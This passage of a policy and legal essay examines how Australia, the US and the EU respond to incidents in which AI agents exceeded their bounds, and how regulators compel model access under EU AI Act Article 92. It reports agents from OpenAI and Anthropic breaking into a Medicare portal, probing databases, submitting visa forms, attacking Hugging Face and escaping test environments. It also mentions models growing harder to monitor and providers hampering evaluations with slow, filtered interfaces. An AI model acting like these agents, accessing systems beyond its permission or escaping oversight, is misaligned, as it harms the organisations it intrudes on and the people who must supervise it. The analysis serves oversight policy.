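Officials also had their own reasons to keep the matter quiet. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The agency was still checking its logs, which gave it some reason to wait. But his message shows that a company that tells a government about an incident can then come under pressure from that government not to tell anyone else.

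The first public account was also too reassuring. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and retrieved configuration details. Another of its models had sent specially crafted queries to a national parks service in New South Wales to work out hidden details of the service's database. The government could not learn what had happened from a single notice and also needed OpenAI's records.

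### Why the police did not investigate

Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and Albanese said a taskforce would consider whether to refer it to the police. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation. The force told a parliamentary inquiry that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a HeadTopics article compiled partly by AI from other news reports. If that account is right, the explanation is strange, because the victim was the government itself, which had known about the breach since September and could have reported it.

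A prosecution would probably have failed in any case. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. A model is not a person in law, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to break into the portal. Australian law can also hold a company responsible for a crime that its culture encouraged or tolerated, but prosecutors would have had to prove that OpenAI's culture did so. HeadTopics goes further and states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this.

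Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing them to a person who fires a gun they believed was empty. The comparison suggests an offence based on carelessness, which the government's review asked officials to consider.

### What Australia accepted and what it enacted

The Australian government commissioned a "rapid review" in September. The *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published on 24 September, asked the reviewers to consider what AI firms should have to report, how they should cooperate during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter one.

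On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so by accepting it the government agreed only to consider a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no date for one to start.

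CNA's report still described ministers' statements fairly, because the ministers promised more than the review had recommended. Albanese announced that an AI bill, which the government plans to introduce in 2027, would include mandatory protections, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties.

| Measure | What the review recommended | What the government announced |
|---|---|---|
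| Incident reporting | Consider making it mandatory, with a deadline | The planned law will require companies to report quickly |
| Protection for companies that report | Explore options | Companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics |
| Independent evaluation | The AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs | Developers will have to let outsiders test their models |
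| "Failure to prevent" offence | Consider options for reform | Officials will work on it with the police |

None of this was law by early December 2026. Australia already required operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. But that duty falls on the organisation under attack, and Services Australia learned of the June breach only from OpenAI.

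The review based its proposed protection for reporting companies on Australia's "limited use" rules. Under these rules, officials generally can't use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident to penalise that company, although a regulator can still collect the same evidence in other ways. A similar rule would make reporting less risky for the developer without excusing the conduct reported. An exemption from penalties would be more generous, and would need the same limits as any other safe harbour.

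The "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a company if a model it developed engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

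The June breach shows how a court might apply the AI version. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI gave internet access to a model without its usual safeguards, and that its monitoring missed the intrusion for weeks. OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen anything like it. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Marles called the breach the first of its kind in the world to be reported to a government. That defence would be much weaker for a similar breach today. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, and OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for it.

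This offence is easier to reconcile with the non-interference thesis than a reporting duty is, because it punishes a company only when its own model has harmed somebody. It also responds to the AI researcher Toby Walsh's complaint that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But Walsh's solution is to make the people in charge criminally liable, whereas the recommended offence applies to companies.

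The Australian plans also include an access duty. Stanciuc reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent testing. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a broader proposal from a bipartisan parliamentary committee, which would place independent experts inside leading AI companies and make early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. A developer that trains its models elsewhere could ignore that condition, and its AI agents could still reach Australian websites. A condition on selling models to Australian customers would affect more companies.

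OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting in Australia. That support makes it harder for OpenAI's competitors to claim that such a duty would be unworkable.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The American demand followed a less harmful incident. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that no agency systems were compromised.

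The next day Axios published a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had just set up to oversee AI policy. As summarised in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force said every AI company must disclose and remedy security incidents involving its models, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later its leaders warned that late notification, inadequate corrective action and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

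The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan adds, citing Bloomberg, that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

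A company has to obey the Force only if an existing law supports the demand. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to impose a duty on a private company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because he believed the army could not do without steel. The Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. Describing the duty to report as a national security obligation is therefore not enough to make it legally binding.

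The Federal Trade Commission has the most useful powers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file annual or special reports and answer questions in writing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could similarly order developers to list every incident in which a model entered someone else's system. A company that ignored the order would face a daily penalty, and a court could order it to comply. But the commission would have to issue the order itself, because a White House statement does not count as one.

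The FTC might also be able to use its consumer protection powers against a developer that fails to give notice. Its staff argued in 2022 that a company that suffers a data breach may act unlawfully if it withholds information that would help people protect themselves, even where no breach notification law applies. The same reasoning could extend to a developer whose model caused the breach. The FTC would still have to show that the silence was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and the 20 unprocessed visa applications did not injure any consumers. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

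In September Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can demand documents and testimony in such an investigation, so it may uncover incidents that a company has hidden. But the investigation does not require anyone to report future incidents.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, but it contains no general duty to report it. Another federal statute makes it a crime to conceal a felony, though courts require an active step, such as destroying evidence, so silence alone isn't enough. There may also be no felony to conceal if the only intruder was a model and no person intended the intrusion.

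The government would have a firm legal basis for requiring notice if it wrote the duty into its procurement contracts, because companies would agree to it by signing. The Defense Department already requires many of its contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it could add a clause about models that act outside their instructions. The clause would bind only companies that sell to the government, however, and the Force claimed to be addressing all AI companies. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry, is another possible legal basis.

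The Force's demand is therefore not legally enforceable on its own. It may influence companies that want federal contracts or fear an investigation. Anthropic's behaviour is not evidence of this, because it told the State Department about the visa applications before the Force published its statement.

### What a duty to repair would involve

The Force wanted companies to remedy incidents as well as report them, which makes its statement the clearest example of an assistance duty for AI developers. It did not explain what a remedy includes. The Medicare breach suggests the following tasks:

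- Stop the agent and check that no other agent still has access.
- Give the victim a log of the commands the agent sent and the files it read, copied or changed.
- Explain the flaw in enough detail for the victim to fix it.
- Find the copied data in the developer's own systems and delete it, including from any data it might use for training.
- Tell the victim about files the agent left behind, so that the victim can decide how to remove them.
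- Pay the reasonable costs of the investigation and repairs.

OpenAI did some of this voluntarily. In its email, it offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and it told ITPro that it was giving the affected organisations technical information. But the Australian Signals Directorate did not help to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team until 17 September, and the call was set for 22 September. Part of that delay was the government's fault. A duty to hand over logs within, say, two days of a request would have spared Services Australia some of the work of checking OpenAI's account for completeness against its own records.

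The visa case required much less. Anthropic needed to identify the 20 applications so that the department could discard them, and to confirm, as it did to the Force, that the activity had stopped.

"Corrective action" might also mean internal changes at the developer. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Such changes protect future victims, but a past victim cannot check them and usually has no legal right to demand them, so a regulator should be the one to order them.

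The Force's statement gave nobody a right to sue, so victims in the United States would have to rely on older law. There are three main possibilities, each with a serious weakness:

- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** lets a victim sue for compensation or a court order if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems counts towards that amount, so many victims would qualify. But they would have to show that the developer accessed their systems intentionally.
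- **Negligence** does not require intent. But courts are often unwilling to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which are the most likely result of an intrusion like the one in June.
- **Trespass** to a computer can also be hard to prove. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required damage to the system or interference with how it works. An agent that reads files and leaves may cause neither.

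Even a victim that wins in court will usually get money rather than help. Judges are reluctant to order skilled work they would have to supervise, and a lawsuit takes months or years when the victim needs the logs within days. A legislature that wanted developers to help could give victims a specific right to the logs, with a penalty for each day of delay.

The moral case for such a right is strong, since even the libertarians Nozick, Narveson and Rothbard accepted that a wrongdoer may have to put things right. A developer could still argue that it did nothing wrong because it took every reasonable precaution, but the ordinary reasons for helping would still apply, and copying logs takes little effort.

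On this view the right belongs to the victim. The State Department could insist on a remedy for the visa applications because its own website had received them. The Force would have a weaker claim to insist on one for a private company that didn't want it. Some victims will refuse, because accepting help may mean showing more of their network to the company whose model broke into it.

### The Accord and the voluntary practices

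Unlike the Force, two other federal measures of autumn 2026 are not presented as mandatory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued the ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents. A developer that ignored them would take a legal risk if a victim later sued, because a court in a negligence case can treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Agencies could also make the practices a condition of their contracts.

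The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge that several AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

Trump's phrase fits the non-interference thesis well. The signatories agreed to these duties, so their promises could be morally enforceable even though no court will enforce them. (Rothbard would have disagreed, because he held that a mere promise transfers no property and that the law should not enforce it.) A company that has signed would also struggle to argue that an outside audit violates its freedom, because it said it would accept one.

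The law might still apply indirectly to a broken promise. The FTC has brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary agreement on transferring personal data from Europe. It could do the same to a developer that falsely advertised that it followed the Accord. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a developer that signed the Accord but never mentioned it to its customers.

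Federal agencies also received advice in November to limit liability for 12 months. Accounts differ on whether the relief is meant for developers that report incidents or for the victims of AI-driven attacks. Relief for developers would encourage them to report, as a safe harbour does. Relief for victims would protect organisations that might otherwise face penalties for weak security, but it would give developers no reason to report. In either case, the advice can restrain only the agencies. Congress would have to pass a law to stop a hospital from suing a developer, or California from continuing its case against OpenAI.

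### Legislating later or declaring a duty now

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer discovers that its agent has broken into hospital networks in Sydney and Chicago, and says nothing for three months. Australia's new reporting law won't exist yet. In the United States the developer will have defied the Super Intelligence Force, but no court can fine it for that alone. Unless a state law or some other statute applies, its silence may be lawful in both countries.

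The main difference is the informal pressure a developer would face. American officials have warned companies publicly, and could withhold contracts or open an investigation. That may frighten a large developer more than a $1 million fine. But officials can use such pressure against a company they dislike and spare one they favour. The Force's statement, as reported, also sets no deadline and does not define an incident precisely, so a company can't be sure it has complied. Even if developers may rightly be forced to report, they should not be punished under a rule this vague.

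A statute can fix these problems by defining the incident, setting the deadline and letting the developer appeal, but it takes much longer. The Australian government has accepted that OpenAI will escape punishment for the breach that prompted the law. That is reasonable, since punishing a company under a rule made after the event would be unfair. But the longer the bill takes, the more incidents will occur before the law applies. Parliament could first pass a short law requiring only notice to the victim and to one staffed government office, then debate model testing and criminal offences.

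The Australian plan also has a gap that the American demand does not. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including rapid notice to the government and independent evaluation. None would require a company to notify or help the organisation whose systems a model has entered, although the review's terms of reference had raised cooperation during incidents. The reporting laws in Europe, California and New York have the same gap. Services Australia received its notice directly because it was both the victim and part of the government. Under the six obligations as listed, a private hospital would have to rely on officials to pass the warning on.

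## Access to models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act

A regulator that relies on incident reports learns only what the developer has noticed and written down. To check a report or look for dangers the developer missed, officials need to examine the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market and to fine a company that refuses. It had not announced any demands by early December, so nobody knows yet how a company or a court would respond.

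The main texts are *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, and the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which adds the procedural detail and took effect on 10 August.

### The procedure

The Commission will usually start with written questions. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider (a company that puts a model on the market) for the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

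The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots built on a model. Under those rules, nobody has to answer a simple request, though a false answer can lead to a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 91, which covers requests about models, has no separate category for simple requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request. But a company that ignored one could argue that the title led it to think a reply was optional.

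After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model under Article 92 on two grounds. It may assess whether a provider is complying with the Act if the provider's answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The second ground is more useful for preventing harm because it doesn't require the provider to have broken a rule, given a bad answer or had an incident. For the same reason, it is harder to justify to someone who thinks force may only be used in response to wrongdoing.

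If the Commission wants access, its decision must give reasons, set a deadline and specify the technical means. These can include:

- An API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.
- The source code and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone would need to run a copy.
- The servers that host the model.
- Tools for inspecting and changing the model's internal state while it runs.
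- Every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The decision can also set minimum speeds. The Commission must ask only for what suits the purpose of the evaluation, so it would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check a copyright policy.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, chosen from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list or through an open call. When it judges the experts' independence, it must consider any owners, managers or staff they share with a developer, and any contract they have had with a developer during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible, because few people can test the most capable models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection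 does not stop the evaluation.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a provider's offices and take what it has refused to supply. Article 75a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets the AI Office carry out remote or on-site inspections, but only for the AI systems it supervises. According to Mondaq, these include systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so ChatGPT would presumably qualify. An inspection of ChatGPT might turn up evidence about its underlying model, though the Office would have to tell OpenAI the subject and purpose of the investigation at the time.

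The immediate penalty for intentionally or negligently refusing access is therefore a fine. The maximum is the same as for a missing incident report, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 101 and the implementing regulation also mention "periodic penalty payments", such as daily penalties, but neither expressly authorises the Commission to impose them. This is a serious weakness, because a daily penalty is the best tool against a company that could still comply but won't. Without it, the Commission would have to impose a single fine that reflected how long the refusal had lasted. If the company still refused, the Commission would presumably have to issue a new access decision and repeat the whole procedure.

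Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can see the documents the findings rely on. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it under Article 93, and can fine a provider that does not comply. It can require a provider to reduce an EU-wide risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. A provider that blocks the evaluation therefore also blocks this milder measure. No such condition applies to restriction or withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses access may thus leave the Commission to choose between a fine and taking the model off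 the market. (There is also a friendlier way out, since a provider can offer commitments during talks and the Commission can make them binding.)

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Refusing access would easily meet the second condition. The first is harder, because the Commission would have to show that a model was dangerous after the provider had stopped it from examining the model. A provider could also argue that the power to order interim measures comes from an implementing regulation, which may only fill in the details of the Act, and that Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such measures.

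A provider is unlikely to escape a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to talks or opens proceedings, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If a provider refused access in March 2027 and granted it a year later, the Commission could impose a fine until at least March 2033, or until March 2038 if it kept restarting the period. It would then have five more years to collect the money.

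### Unreleased models

The Commission may be unable to examine the most dangerous models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, includes the research exemption that complicates incident reporting, so the exemption limits access too. If the Commission had asked to examine the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack, or the experimental one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI could have argued that Article 92 did not cover it.

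Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission may try to avoid the exemption by looking at the company's conduct instead. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument could justify asking how OpenAI runs its tests, but it is a weaker basis for demanding access to a model that the definition excludes.

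The exemption makes the power easier to defend morally, because it keeps the duty to give access close to a condition of selling a model in Europe. If the EU extended the power to models that a company only uses internally, it would have to show that running them endangers other people.

### Why access is harder to enforce than a report

A developer fulfils a reporting duty by sending an accurate report on time. A duty to give access lasts as long as the evaluation, which could be weeks, and a developer can perform it badly without ever refusing. Evaluators need working accounts, and they need engineers who can explain the company's internal tools and repair failed connections. A fine can make a company assign an engineer, but making the engineer helpful is much harder.

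The Commission also has to judge whether the access is good enough, and the provider knows more about that than the Commission does. An official who has never worked at an AI company may not know that the provider's researchers have a faster interface or a version of the model without safety filters, whereas any official can see that a report leaves out the date of an incident.

Access can be slow even when the company has agreed to give it. In late May 2026 Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it could not use Mythos 5.1, a newer version Anthropic already had.

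The US government caused some of that delay. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed US government permission to share the model, and the White House restricted foreign access for a time. An Article 92 decision could set a deadline for Anthropic but not for the White House. A company that couldn't obey both the Commission and the US government would have a good argument for a low fine or none. But the Commission could still ask the company to withdraw the model from the EU market, because Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to show that the company was at fault.

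### A slow, filtered interface

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a model already on the market can hack into company networks without help. Its experts prepare 100 tasks and plan to have the model attempt each one ten times. An average attempt takes 200,000 tokens, the word fragments a model produces one after another, so the whole evaluation takes 200 million. If the experts can run 100 sessions at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, they will finish in about 11 hours.

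The provider supplies an interface with only five sessions, each producing ten tokens a second. The same evaluation now takes 46 days. If access lasts 30 days, the experts will complete about 65% of the evaluation.

The provider has also left on the safety filter it uses for the public. Suppose the model could complete 40 of the tasks without the filter, and the filter blocks nine in ten of these. The experts will see about four successes and may conclude that the model is mediocre at hacking.

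The provider will say that it has given access, that its servers are busy with paying customers, and that the public only uses the model with the filter on. The danger to the public does depend partly on the filter, but users find ways around filters, a thief who stole the weights could run the model without one, and OpenAI had switched its own filters off when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The result would depend heavily on the wording of the Commission's decision. If the decision had required access at 5,000 tokens a second with the filter off, the experts could prove the breach from their own records in an afternoon. If it had required only API access, the Commission would have to rely on the general rule that a provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. The two sides could then argue for months about how many attempts the experts needed.

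The best standard of comparison is the access the provider gives its own staff. If its safety team runs similar tests at full speed without the filter, the provider will find it hard to explain why the Commission's experts can't do the same. Before writing the access decision, the Commission should therefore use an Article 91 request to ask how the provider tests its models, and it could fine the provider for a false answer.

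A provider could stall by improving the interface a little after each complaint. The Commission would do better to set a date for a short trial run and treat a failed trial as a failure to give access.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported on them by the 26th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model security, external testing and post-release monitoring, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a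 preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what companies say about their models.

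The Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the questions on Friday 6 November, though Bloomberg's sources mention a request in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

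Virkkunen's explanation for the new questions is a good argument for using Article 92, because companies cannot give information in written answers that they don't have. She said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

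Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories including members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

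A lack of staff may be one reason for caution. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could also increase tension with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

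### The precedent of X

The EU has already tried to force one technology company, the social network X, to give outside researchers access to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to let qualified researchers access data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and share counts. X banned researchers from collecting this data automatically, and the Commission found that X's official procedure for requesting access created unnecessary obstacles.

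The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, sent its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate archive of advertisements. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

The case shows that the Commission is willing to fine an American company for obstructing access. However, the fine came nearly two years after proceedings opened. A developer may release several new models in that time, so if a case under the AI Act were equally slow, the Commission would punish the company without anyone learning whether its current models were safe.

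Researchers also went to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, sued X for data about the German election of 23 February 2025. On 6 February, a Berlin court ordered X to provide it, but X challenged the judge for bias, and the election took place before the nonprofit had the data. In May, the court ruled against the nonprofit because the case was not urgent enough for an injunction. In 2026, a higher Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit data about Hungary's April election.

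Article 92 gives researchers no such right. Only the Commission can demand access to a model, so neither a university nor a company whose network the model has attacked could use the article to gain access. There is a good reason for the difference, since a model's weights are much more dangerous than public posts if misused. But if the Commission chooses not to act, nobody else can use this power.

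Two other cases under the same law are closer to the slow, filtered interface. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. The Commission was evidently prepared to treat poor access as a breach even without an outright refusal. But an evaluator may have no way to tell that a model could have done better, whereas researchers can often tell when public posts are missing from a dataset.

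### Access by other routes

Illinois has chosen audits. Those that its law, SB 315, requires from 2028 will check whether developers follow their own safety rules. An auditor can do much of this from documents and interviews, and a missing audit is as easy to notice as a missing report. The duty is therefore easier to enforce than Article 92, but it may reveal less. A developer with weak rules could pass every year, and an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests without finding out what the model can do. (An American state that wanted to inspect models itself would also face constitutional limits.)

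Governments can also test models by agreement, as the AI Security Institute does in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does in the United States. In May the Trump administration announced agreements to see models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. Such agreements can cover unreleased models, which Article 92 may not. But a company that gives access voluntarily can also withhold it. The British institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

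In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to more intrusive access by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and notice problems that no official would have thought to ask about. The value of the promise depends on its terms, because an evaluator working under limits like those on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would learn little that the company wanted to hide.

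A contract could fix this by giving the evaluator a right to see particular records and publish its findings. Someone who accepts the non-interference thesis could support enforcing the contract, since the company would have agreed to it. The problem is that the company can decline to sign.

Article 92 could be useful even if the Commission seldom invokes it, because a developer that knows the Commission can order access has a reason to offer reasonable terms first. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but nothing published so far shows that the powers were the reason.

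### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders their models' weights. A thief who copied them would have the whole model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Each additional person with access makes theft a little more likely, so a badly run safety evaluation could lead to a theft that harms the public as well as the company.

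The implementing regulation requires experts to commit to confidentiality and appropriate security. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them. In proceedings for a fine, the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets. It can require a company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission can decide to disclose anything.

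These rules partly answer Katz's objection that outsiders cannot check how heavy a claimed burden is. Officials who are legally bound to secrecy can examine a supposed trade secret and decide whether it is one. But the rules don't set a specific technical standard for protecting weights or specify where an evaluation should take place.

The safest arrangement is usually for evaluators to work with the weights on the provider's own servers, without taking a copy. A provider could insist on this on the ground that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Using the Commission's own test environments would give it more independence, but putting the weights there would create a second target for thieves. Many evaluations don't need the weights at all. To test whether a model can break into a network, experts mainly need a fast interface with the filters off. They might need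 the weights to study the model's internal workings, or to retrain it to check for hidden abilities.

The rule on logging is harder to get right. The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This stops the provider from reading the test questions and training its next model to pass them. But companies also use logs to notice when someone is stealing a model's weights or a model has escaped from a test. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and a test run by the Commission's experts could go wrong in the same way. If the Commission makes a provider switch off its logging, it should keep complete logs of its own and hand over the relevant part if anything goes wrong. The regulation allows this, because the Commission may have logging switched off only as far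 as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

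## X.AI v. Bonta and the constitutional limits on compelled disclosure and access

An American developer that objects to a disclosure law can ask a court to block it before the state has fined anyone. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect. The courts hearing *X.AI v. Bonta* have to decide how far a state may make an AI company reveal what it knows. The case isn't about incidents or inspections, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be upheld or struck down on similar reasoning.

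### What California wants published

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including those released as far back as 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It has to address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes. They include:

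- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- whether the developer uses synthetic data, which software generates.

The summary doesn't have to list individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, trained on one of her drawings. She might learn which source to check, but the law doesn't expressly entitle her to a searchable list.

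xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued, and said that this gave away no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, as in its case against OpenAI. The state would not rule out doing so. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), that was enough for Judge Jesus Bernal to hold that xAI had standing, meaning the right to bring the case.

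### The three claims and the refused injunction

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to suspend the law during the lawsuit, on three grounds:

- AB 2013 compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. xAI added that consumers care how a model performs, so only its competitors would benefit from technical details about its data.
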